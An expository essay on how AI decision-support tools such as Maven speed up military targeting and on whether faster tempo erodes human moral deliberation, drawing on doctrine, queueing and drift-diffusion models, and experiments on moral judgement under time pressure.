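# Decision tempo and moral deliberation in AI-assisted military command

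## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack and with what. For air strikes, missiles and long-range artillery, it is mostly office work. Analysts collect reports on a place or person, specialists estimate what a given bomb would do there, lawyers read the file, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Over the past decade, the United States, Israel, Ukraine and other countries have introduced artificial intelligence into this work. Software now searches drone and satellite images for possible targets, ranks them and matches them with weapons, and staffs get through far more targets in a day than before. Part of the work is moral, because someone has to decide whether the target is what it seems, whether anything justifies the harm to civilians nearby, and whether to strike at all. Officers, lawyers and ethicists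 disagree about how these decisions are affected when the rest of the process speeds up.

### One target, from first report to approval

The American process is the best documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main US manual on targeting, divides it into six phases, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still has all six.

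Suppose a drone crew reports lorries unloading crates at night behind a warehouse on the edge of a town. The commander of the joint force has already issued guidance on which kinds of target matter most, who may approve what, and which rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force) apply. An intelligence analyst opens an electronic folder on the warehouse and begins recording what the building is for, who uses it, what the enemy would lose without it, and what stands next door. If there is a high risk that the analysts have misread the building, or if civilians may be using it too, the commander can ask the wider intelligence agencies to check the file. This optional check is called vetting. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies and leave less attention for the doubtful cases. If an agency does raise doubts, the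 commander is not bound by them.

Next, a board must validate the warehouse as a target by checking that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If it passes, it goes on the list of targets that forces may attack, perhaps with a restriction such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a no-strike list.

Then specialists work out which weapon would do the intended damage, and trained, certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and their property. A military lawyer reviews both the choice of target and the forces assigned to it. If the expected harm passes a threshold for that theatre of war, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Otherwise it stays with the joint force commander or a delegate. This commander normally sees a ranked list of targets with a briefing, and approves, rejects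 or changes the list. The warehouse is one line on it. The unit that flies the mission confirms the target again before releasing a weapon, and analysts assess the damage afterwards.

For aircraft, the last part of this process takes 72 hours. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this into 12 hours to turn strategy into direction, 24 to develop and rank targets, 30 to match them with weapons, aircraft and crews, and 6 to write the orders. The stages overlap a little, and the orders go out 12 hours before the flying day begins. Much of the coordination relies on spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. One of the two researchers saw the wait repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, the American commander, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

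### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, in which staff research, check and list a target in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets that forces find or confirm while operations are under way. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes the two by whether there is time to put the target into a plan, and calls it a mistake to think of deliberate targeting as being for buildings and dynamic targeting for vehicles.

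If the drone crew had seen a rocket launcher on the back of a lorry, the sequence would be find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first three steps, somebody detects the launcher, confirms its identity and position, and keeps a sensor on it. In the "target" step, operations staff validate the target, check the law and the rules of engagement, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and get a decision. Most of the work that took days or weeks for the warehouse has to fit into this step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence as in deliberate targeting, but accept that staff may know the target in less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out every step from "find" to "engage" by itself, with a much shorter approval.

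In the air war against the Islamic State, a deliberate target took four to six weeks on average to win approval, while a dynamic one could be approved in minutes if a high-level officer signed off, according to Military Times' *Inside the anti-Islamic State air campaign command center* (2016). In Lawfare, a site on national security law, a former Navy lawyer who advised a strike cell gives similar ranges, with dynamic strikes sometimes taking minutes or hours and deliberate ones several weeks or months. Dynamic strikes made up 85 percent of the total.

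Hurried approval predates the current software, but hurrying through so many strikes seems to be new. The planned air cycle handles hundreds of targets at a time, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that only a small number of aircraft stand by for targets outside the plan. The coalition against the Islamic State carried out nearly 15,000 strikes in about two years, or roughly twenty a day. In the Iran war of 2026, by contrast, US forces settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, as Pigman (2026) reported in *AI at war*.

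### Why commanders want speed

Tempo is the speed and rhythm of a force's operations relative to its enemy's. The standard argument for high tempo comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what was observed), deciding and acting. Each action changes the situation for both sides, so the side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Because the advantage is relative and the enemy may also be getting faster, a commander can't treat any speed as fast enough.

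There are also more ordinary reasons to strike quickly. The launcher will drive away, disappear among other lorries, or fire on somebody. A commander may learn something tonight that makes thirty old targets urgent by tomorrow. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, makes the most extreme case for speed. Pigman reports him arguing that a system like the one his software company sells, which cuts the time from detection to destruction from hours to seconds, makes an adversary obsolete.

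Boyd's argument fits the launcher much better than the warehouse, which stays in place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also treat haste as appropriate only in some cases. They say a commander in a major war may accept more risk to civilians to respond quickly against an enemy's weapons of mass destruction, while a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination. Their main advice for going faster is to settle as much as possible beforehand, including the criteria, the priorities, and who talks to whom.

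Slow decisions can also harm people. If soldiers leave a school they had occupied, the school may no longer be a lawful target, but a file that nobody has updated for a month will not show the change.

### What the software does

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built largely by Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates about 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

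In the warehouse example, Maven would put drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in the images, and an analyst reviews the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects a detection and designates it as a target. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or units that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After a person approves, the system can send the target data and the fire order directly to an artillery unit, and the staff watch the result on the same screen. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments to this list.

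Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a later addition. They let officers ask questions about the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude filled this role at the start of the Iran war.

The gains in speed look real. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. An anonymous official credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement. That is a much bigger claim, and the fact that people review the labels quickly is thin support for it. The number of targets per person does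 not show how many targets were wrong.

The old process took weeks, but little of that time may have been spent on deliberation. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This is one man's impression, and he has a stake in the programme. Still, it is a reason to distinguish the total length of the process from review time, meaning the person-minutes available to examine one proposed target before somebody approves it.

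In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about automation that feeds weather forecasts directly into a targeting system. The officer using the system may not know how good the forecasts are, or whether any forecaster has looked at them, and may take a risk on expired data. An officer looking at a yellow box may likewise not know how reliable or current it is, or whether anyone has checked it.

Maven is a decision-support system, so a person approves each strike. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, have existed for decades. Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch on that mode. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira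 and Probasco quote. Taken at face value, his statement establishes who decides, but not how much that person knew or how long he or she looked. RUSI also rejects the idea that a machine takes in raw data and puts out an approved target, but warns that when people and machines work at such different paces, the technology may end up driving the decision.

### The moral part of the decision

Moral deliberation here means weighing the reasons for and against using force, including doubts about the facts and the option of not striking. Some of it depends on evidence and some on values, and in practice people mix the two.

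Identification is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether crates hold rockets or flour. Distinction is the legal duty to attack only military objectives and never civilians as such. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. If the staff get the facts wrong, careful reasoning afterwards will not protect the people harmed by the mistake. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, US forces struck a building after they saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. The object was a child, according to a military review that The New York Times obtained.

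Even here, someone must make a value judgement about how sure is sure enough. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), forces that are unsure whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that a legal presumption may demand more certainty than combat allows. A better camera can reduce the doubt, but people must still decide who should bear the remaining risk of error.

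The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage". Suppose the estimate for the warehouse is four dead civilians. That number is a forecast and could be wrong. The military advantage is also a forecast, usually a vaguer one. Whether the harm is "excessive" is a value judgement that can't be calculated, because there is no common unit for rockets and lives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept this and rule out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" where civilians may die. Commanders nearly always have a military lawyer's advice in real time, according to another article in Lawfare, but they reach the conclusion themselves.

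Precautions are the steps a force must take, where feasible, to verify its targets and reduce civilian harm, including cancelling an attack when the target turns out to be wrong. The force might use a smaller bomb, give a warning, or strike at an hour when the workers have gone home. Whether they do go home is a fact that somebody can check, but it takes a value judgement to decide whether another hour of watching is worth the risk that the crates will be moved. Pressure to decide quickly affects that judgement more directly than any other.

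A commander may also turn down a strike that every lawyer has cleared, since the law permits such strikes but does not require them. The warehouse may be more useful as a source of intelligence, or there may be a way to get the same result without explosives. The commander may also decide that destroying the warehouse does not justify four deaths, even if a court would never call them excessive. The algorithm that CSIS describes ranks the means for a given strike, so the person at the screen has to raise the option of not striking.

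## The theory: whether faster systems take time from judgement or give it back

Some supporters of AI in targeting argue that speed wins wars and saves lives, and that people still make the decision. Others argue that software can take over the clerical work and leave officers more time to think. Critics reply that speed and scale weaken the moral restraint of the people who approve strikes. These arguments are mostly predictions about behaviour. Supporters and critics disagree less about what the software can do than about what a headquarters will do with the time it saves.

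### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, makes the bluntest case for speed in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and argues that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is roughly how far an AI system does what people intend). Most of the strategy is about adopting new models quickly, with the goal of having them in use within 30 days of their public release. But one of the lead projects is to build AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and the department's AI office must measure "operational cycle-time" and report on it every month.

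Admiral Cooper made a narrower claim during the Iran war. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he describes tools that sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react", while people keep the final decision. If US forces destroy a launcher before it fires, it can't kill anybody. Ten days into the war, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and missile attacks by 90 percent. These declines fit the argument, but they followed a very large bombing campaign, and the figures do not show how much quicker decisions contributed.

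Advocates also expect algorithms to make decisions more precise and so reduce civilian and friendly-fire deaths, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that could plausibly help by searching the area around a proposed target and comparing it with the global no-strike list and any other lists the commander selects. The software can run this check several times for every target, even when an exhausted analyst might skip it. However, the user sets the radius and the number of checks, and the no-strike list may be out of date.

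A fair test has to compare these systems with real officers, who are tired, biased and sometimes afraid. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon will comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He expects machines to pass this test in the air and at sea well before they pass it in a crowded city, if they ever do. Machines can train on far more situations than a soldier can, and they have no fear of death. Critics object that machines' errors are unpredictable, but Heller questions whether that matters to the civilians killed if soldiers' errors would have killed more people.

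For decision support, the equivalent comparison is between a staff with the software and a staff without it, each working at the pace it would in practice. The pace matters because a tool could make every file more accurate and still lead to more civilian deaths if the headquarters approved five times as many strikes.

Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, offer the best reply to the case for speed. They wrote in 2023 that a higher tempo often increases the danger to civilians. Armies sometimes slow down on purpose for this reason, which they call tactical patience. They may wait to learn the "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes around a target and when. Analysts can't learn this before it happens, so if the workers at a warehouse go home on Fridays, somebody has to watch until Friday to find out. Old footage is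 a poor substitute when the situation has changed, as it had in Kabul in August 2021, when a US strike killed ten civilians. Extra time also lets a commander warn people or find a way to avoid using force.

This reply is strong for the warehouse but weak for the launcher, which may fire before anyone learns the routines of people living nearby. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, Burak Oktenli suggests keeping both speed and judgement by doing the judging beforehand. Before US bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, planners had spent years deciding which weapon to use and how many to drop. The bombing took about 25 minutes, and the crews had almost no moral decisions left to make. Oktenli accepts that these targets were easy to study and that nobody can script most combat. He asks that, at any tempo, there be some point, open to inspection, where a person with authority decided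 and someone checked that the data were still valid.

### The case for saved time

An article from West Point's Modern War Institute makes the most hopeful version of the second argument. It describes software that combines terrain, enemy forces and enemy doctrine into several possible enemy plans, then plays out hundreds of responses, leaving leaders free to work out what the enemy intends, apply ethics and make strategy. In another Modern War Institute article, officers who tried a planning tool make a more modest claim. People still had to validate the essential tasks, assumptions and risks, but four hours into a 24-hour deadline they began with a structured draft instead of empty paragraphs.

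Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give a reason this might improve moral decisions as well as paperwork. They treat judgement as a limited resource. Fatigue, stress and too many decisions use it up, and rest restores it. In their example, an enemy is massing aircraft and ground forces, and a commander can just about cope with the decisions she faces but knows that one more front would be too much. If she carries on alone, she will start to miss things, probably without noticing. Letting a machine sort the surveillance data, or launch interceptors at incoming missiles, saves her attention for decisions that need it.

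Wood and Rebera attach strict conditions to this. By default, a commander should not use a system whose workings nobody can see. She should first try simpler software or hand tasks to subordinates, and she has to be honest with herself about when she is reaching her limit.

Stewart and Hinds anticipated the argument and think it oversimplifies how targeting works. They quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". Officers come to understand a situation by working through it, so the clerical work may be hard to separate from the thinking. An analyst who reads forty dull reports to fill in the folder on the warehouse may notice that the lorries come only on market days. If a summary leaves this out, the commander gets an answer sooner but knows less about the place.

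Even if clerical work and judgement separate cleanly, it is not obvious how the saved time will be used. Suppose a target file takes an hour of staff time, with 50 minutes of clerical work and 10 minutes of weighing the case, and software cuts the clerical work to 5 minutes. The staff could still finish one file an hour and weigh each case for 55 minutes, or they could keep the 10 minutes and finish four files an hour. If the headquarters demands six, they have only 5 minutes to weigh each case, half as long as before the software.

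So the same program can give time back or take it away. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco believe AI can speed up the planning of air missions while keeping human judgement intact, and they expect it to save manpower and add flexibility. A headquarters that cuts staff and plans faster has already used up most of the hours saved, which leaves few for deliberation. The 20-person cell that matched the output of 2,000 people is impressive because it needed so few people, but its members did not gain time to reflect.

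### Review time and the queue

In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan doubts that a human decision is worth much when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Judgement then risks becoming "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Whether this happens depends partly on how many files there are and how many people read them.

If twenty reviewers are on duty for 24 hours, they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes between them. That is 28.8 person-minutes per target for 1,000 targets, or 5.8 for 5,000. Everyone who has to review a target shares that time. If an analyst, a weapons specialist, a civilian-harm specialist and a lawyer divide it equally, each has about seven minutes per target in the first case and less than a minute and a half in the second. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in the same 24 hours,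 without sleeping, would have 86 seconds for each.

*90 Second War*, published on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives a more alarming figure of under 48 seconds per target for the opening of the Iran war. This matches about 900 strikes in 12 hours, but it holds only if everyone reviewed one target at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have had eight minutes per target.

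These figures are illustrative. The twenty reviewers are invented, and a count of strikes does not show how many people checked them or when. On the first night of a planned war, many targets have already gone through deliberate targeting, so the last review only has to confirm that nothing has changed. A few minutes may be enough for that, provided that someone did the long review and someone can tell whether the file is still accurate.

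The average also doesn't show how a staff divides its time. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are familiar military sites that need 10 minutes each, the reviewers have 19,800 minutes left for the other 100, or more than three hours apiece. This is probably the best practical version of the argument that software frees people to think, and it resembles the Joint Chiefs' advice to save vetting for doubtful cases. It works only if someone correctly identifies the 100 targets that need the extra time.

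When software produces files faster than people can review them, a headquarters must let the backlog grow or shorten the reviews, unless it adds reviewers or turns files away. Suppose a proper review takes 30 minutes, so that twenty reviewers working around the clock can finish 960 a day. If 1,000 files arrive each day, the backlog grows by 40 a day. If 5,000 arrive, it grows by 4,040.

Delays begin well before the reviewers reach full capacity, because files arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and random review lengths, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(m − n) hours, where m is the number of files the reviewer can finish in an hour and n is the number that arrive. If the reviewer can finish two files an hour, the average is 1 hour when one file arrives an hour, 5 hours when 1.8 arrive and 10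 hours when 1.9 arrive. A staff that wants careful reviews and quick answers therefore needs reviewers who are idle for part of the day, although anyone auditing the headquarters will see them as waste.

Shorter reviews are the more tempting of the two outcomes. A launcher can drive away while its file waits in the backlog, so the harm from delay is easy to see. Everyone can also see the backlog and measure the cycle time, but it is much harder to tell whether a lawyer thought properly about the fourteenth file of the night. Oktenli points to a related problem in coalitions. An allied country's representative can use a "red card" to withdraw from a strike that breaks that country's rules, but the representative needs time to see the target and the evidence first.

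### How restraint might wear away

Programs increasingly choose the doubtful hundred targets, and Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries about this step in *The Triage Trap*. His "triage trap" is a way of working in which software determines which options reach the commander at all. He distinguishes it from automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A commander with automation bias might see three suspicious warehouses and pick the one the software recommends despite better evidence against another. In the triage trap, the commander sees only one warehouse on the screen and approves it, without being offered the other two or the choice of leaving all three alone. Teaching this commander to be sceptical of recommendations would not help much, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

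In one training exercise, Talbert played on the enemy side, which used an AI system to monitor a hotel's cameras. A man from the other team left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head down. The software moved that camera down its list, below others with better matches. An analyst later found the man by rewinding the footage and recognising his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof.

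Human staffs also filter options. The commander in the warehouse example saw a ranked list that other people had prepared, but she could ask them what they had left out and why. A program can provide that information only if someone has built it to. Talbert also accepts that machines may have to act faster than people against incoming missiles or drone swarms. He is concerned with deliberate and strategic strikes, where people had time to think and the organisation rewarded them for not using it.

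In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who both work on the ethics of war, make a deeper objection, about what this work does to people. They start from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary inhibitions against violence weaken, and named three processes. Authorisation lets a person take part without really making a decision, because someone in charge has approved the act. Routinisation splits the act into small technical tasks, so people attend to the details of the job and there are fewer moments at which a moral question could come up. Dehumanisation means the victims stop counting as people.

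Renic and Schwarz see all three in autonomous weapons. The machine's apparent superiority gives it an authority like that of a senior officer, the procedure takes up everyone's attention, and the target becomes a statistical pattern. *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Renic and Schwarz 2023) extends this to systems where people still approve each strike. They are unlikely to know what data the system used or how its makers measured success, and they tend to favour action under time pressure. On this view, human approval offers little reassurance if the system is built to produce more targets.

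Renic and Schwarz draw their evidence from history. In Vietnam, US commanders measured success by counting enemy dead, and soldiers came to treat almost anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. In the American drone programme, the standard for choosing targets slipped from confirmed senior terrorists to much less important men. President Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz also discuss colonial wars and the Nazi camps, but say explicitly that they are not equating these with the use of autonomous weapons.

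These cases show that routine and bad measures of success can erode restraint, but AI was not the cause in any of them, and speed was not always the problem. An intelligence source described drone analysts who, at some point while following a man, stopped using his name. Routine caused this damage, and a longer review would not necessarily undo it. A slow headquarters that measures success by body count could be worse than a fast one that rewards people for rejecting bad targets.

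Another version of the worry is moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) connects it with Kelman's processes. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, develop it for decision support in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what matters in a situation and choose well. People acquire it through practice, since "we become just by doing just acts". An officer who repeatedly defers to the software also forms a habit of deferring. Ringquist and Thompson think this can happen even when the software's advice is better than the officer's own judgement would have been, so a more accurate system would not resolve their concern. Modern War Institute's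 *Neocentaur* raises a similar fear about staff officers who hand routine thinking to AI agents and lose practice at it.

The old process may not have taught judgement well, though. If Drew Cukor is right about how analysts used to spend their days, they had little time to practise weighing evidence, unless gathering it was itself practice. Ringquist and Thompson also grant that an officer who ignores a tool that would improve decisions lacks prudence. Wood and Rebera go further and argue that operators can apply their skill to the system itself, getting to know it as a handler knows an animal and learning to notice when it is near its limits. That seems plausible for a veteran, who already knows what a good decision looks like, but less so for a lieutenant who has only ever worked from the machine's list. Wood and Rebera would themselves withhold these systems from commanders who lack the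 character and judgement to use them.

Heller replies that Renic and Schwarz compare machines with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and confusion, and he knows of no good way to train this out of them. He also thinks that sparing a lawful target out of compassion can make war less humane. Schwarz and Renic (2025) reject the side-by-side comparison as unproductive in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They had already granted in *Crimes of Dispassion* that people commit atrocities in a rage, but argued that people also commit them coldly, as part of a system, and they expect autonomous weapons to encourage atrocities of the second kind.

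Heller complains that his critics never make clear whether they think machines will do worse or would object anyway. The complaint is fair. If restraint matters because it keeps people alive, better counts of the dead could eventually settle the dispute. But those counts could not settle it if killing someone through a process in which nobody really decided is also wrong in itself. Most critics of fast targeting seem to hold both views to some degree.

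### Speed from better evidence or from a lower bar

Psychologists use a simple mathematical model, the drift-diffusion model, to describe how people trade speed against accuracy. It is useful here because it distinguishes two changes that look the same to an observer.

Imagine an analyst who has to decide whether a vehicle on the screen is a rocket launcher or an ordinary lorry. She keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. At each moment the total moves towards the right answer at an average rate v, with random noise of a fixed size (one unit) on top. She stops when the total reaches a threshold. At +a she gives the right answer, and at −a the noise has carried her to the wrong one. So v is the quality of the evidence, and a is how much of it she insists on before deciding. The results are:

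accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The second formula follows from the first. When she stops, the total is either +a or −a, so its average is a times the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers, or a × tanh(av). The total moves at an average rate of v, so dividing its average by v gives the average time she takes.

| Situation | v | a | Correct | Mean time |
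|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Same evidence, lower threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Better evidence, lower threshold | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Better evidence, original threshold | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

The time units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative. An analyst who is pressed to hurry without better evidence moves from the first row to the second. She decides more than three times as fast, but her error rate rises from 12 to 27 percent. An analyst whose software doubles the rate of useful evidence can halve her threshold and move to the third row, where she is faster still and makes no more errors than in the first. The second and third rows take almost the same time, so a headquarters that reports only how much faster it has become has not shown whether its error rate has risen.

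In the model, the last row comes closest to giving time back. The analyst has the better evidence and still requires as much of it as before. She takes more than twice as long as in the third row, but she is quicker than she was originally and makes far fewer mistakes. The difference in accuracy matters more as the number of targets grows. At 88 percent accuracy, about 119 of 1,000 decisions are wrong in one direction or the other, as are about 596 of 5,000. At 98 percent, about 90 of 5,000 are wrong.

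Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the evidence points, on average, to the truth. If the file is out of date, the evidence points the wrong way and v is negative. With v at −0.5, the analyst is right 27 percent of the time with the lower threshold and only 12 percent with the higher one, because every extra minute with the same old file makes her surer of the wrong answer. Oktenli reports that the data behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was roughly nine years old. In such a case, more time helps only if someone uses it to get a new picture or ask a new source.

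The model also takes the two possible answers as given, so it cannot represent Talbert's missing warehouses.

It also needs a right answer for the evidence to converge on. There is a fact about whether a vehicle is a launcher, but none about whether destroying the crates in the warehouse is worth four civilian lives. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, finds that many of the most important questions in deciding whether to go to war "lack definitive answers". Whether Ukraine can succeed, for example, depends on whether success means retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and no amount of data can settle which it means. A commander weighing the four deaths can still use more time well, because a lawyer may object or an analyst may think of a way to get at the crates without a bomb. But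 nobody could score her answer as right or wrong and plot it against the minutes she took.

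## Experiments on moral judgement under time pressure

Experimenters can test whether people answer moral questions differently when they have to hurry, even though nobody can mark a commander's answer about the four deaths right or wrong. Psychologists have been doing this for almost twenty years, mostly with students and online volunteers, and mostly with trolley problems. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would hit the switch, but most would not push the stranger.

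Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person to save more "utilitarian", because it is based on consequences, and the refusal "deontological", because it fits a morality of duties and rights. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, a quick emotional reaction makes people refuse, and slower, effortful reasoning about harms and benefits sometimes overrides that reaction. If the theory is right, people in a hurry should refuse more often. This implies that a rushed officer should be less willing to kill four civilians for a military gain, which critics of fast targeting would be unlikely to predict.

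### Dilemmas against the clock

Greene and colleagues first used mental load instead of a deadline. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (2008), 82 students judged dilemmas while searching for digits. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds but did not slow the others, which fits the theory. It did not change which answers they gave. Another team reran the experiment with 85 people for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, and Greene now counts their result among the evidence that utilitarian answers are not slower.

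In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students moral dilemmas, each of which took them a little under half a minute to read. Half of the students then had at most eight seconds to answer, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering. Those with the deadline answered in less than three seconds on average. They rejected the proposed action more often than those who waited, but only in dilemmas where someone kills an innocent person with his own hands as the means of saving others, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. A second experiment, in which 80 students either answered as quickly as possible or took as long as they liked, gave nearly the same result.

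*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. One group had to answer within 35 seconds, and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Across four dilemmas, the hurried group approved the sacrifice 48.6 percent of the time and the delayed group 45.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

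The table gives the share of answers that approved the sacrifice. The figures for Suter and Hertwig are from their first experiment.

| Experiment and dilemma | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig: hands-on killing as a means | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig: hands-on, death as a side effect | 79% | 74% |
| Suter and Hertwig: impersonal | 58% | 65% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: switch | 66% | 59% |
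| Tinghög and colleagues: footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: fumes (a switch diverts poison gas) | 59% | 55% |
| Tinghög and colleagues: lifeboat | 46% | 51% |

The first row supports Greene's theory, and the lifeboat row leans the same way. The footbridge row goes clearly against it, because hurried people were more willing to push the stranger. The 35-second limit included reading time, so anyone who read at the pace of Suter and Hertwig's students had only about eight seconds left to decide.

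The first row may be the least relevant to targeting. An officer who approves an air strike kills from a distance, and any civilian deaths are a side effect that she foresees but does not need. Her situation is closer to the second and third rows, where Suter and Hertwig found no reliable effect of time.

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) asked each person twice to find out which answer came to mind first. People gave the first answer against a deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and the second with no time limit. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. A wish to look consistent does not seem to explain this, because about 85 percent of final answers were utilitarian, roughly the same share as in a test where people answered only once. Greene has since accepted that neither kind of answer is reliably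 faster. He still thinks they come from different processes, partly because damage to different parts of the brain shifts people's answers in different directions.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used deadlines, mental load, fatigue, stress or instructions to think carefully. On average, the more reflective groups gave more utilitarian answers, as Greene predicts, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the more reflective group would be more utilitarian than a random person from the less reflective group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Small studies that contradicted the theory seem to have gone unpublished. When Rehren corrected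 for this with one standard method, the effect became −0.02.

An average near zero can hide real effects in opposite directions. Most of the variation was between results within the same study, much as in the table. Rehren also found a slightly larger effect, 0.11, in studies that included a check that their method of hurrying or distracting people worked. So time pressure may well matter for particular dilemmas, but it does not generally make people more or less willing to sacrifice others.

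### Worse, or only different

Even a large effect would not have shown that hurried people judge worse, because a person who refuses to push the stranger after three seconds may judge better than one who agrees after three minutes. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) warns against assuming that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition.

It is also hard to tell from an answer how someone reached it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, complain that researchers treat every "yes" as utilitarian reasoning and every "no" as deontological. Someone who says no may be following a rule, guessing, or trying to count lives and making a mistake. This matters more under time pressure, because rushed people probably guess more. Guessing moves any result towards 50 percent, so it could explain some of the rise from 15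 to 25 percent on the footbridge, but not the rise from 59 to 66 percent on the switch.

How people use extra time may matter as much as how much they have. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more responsive to moral rules. On the simplest reading of Greene's theory, more thought should instead have made them more likely to judge by the number of lives saved.

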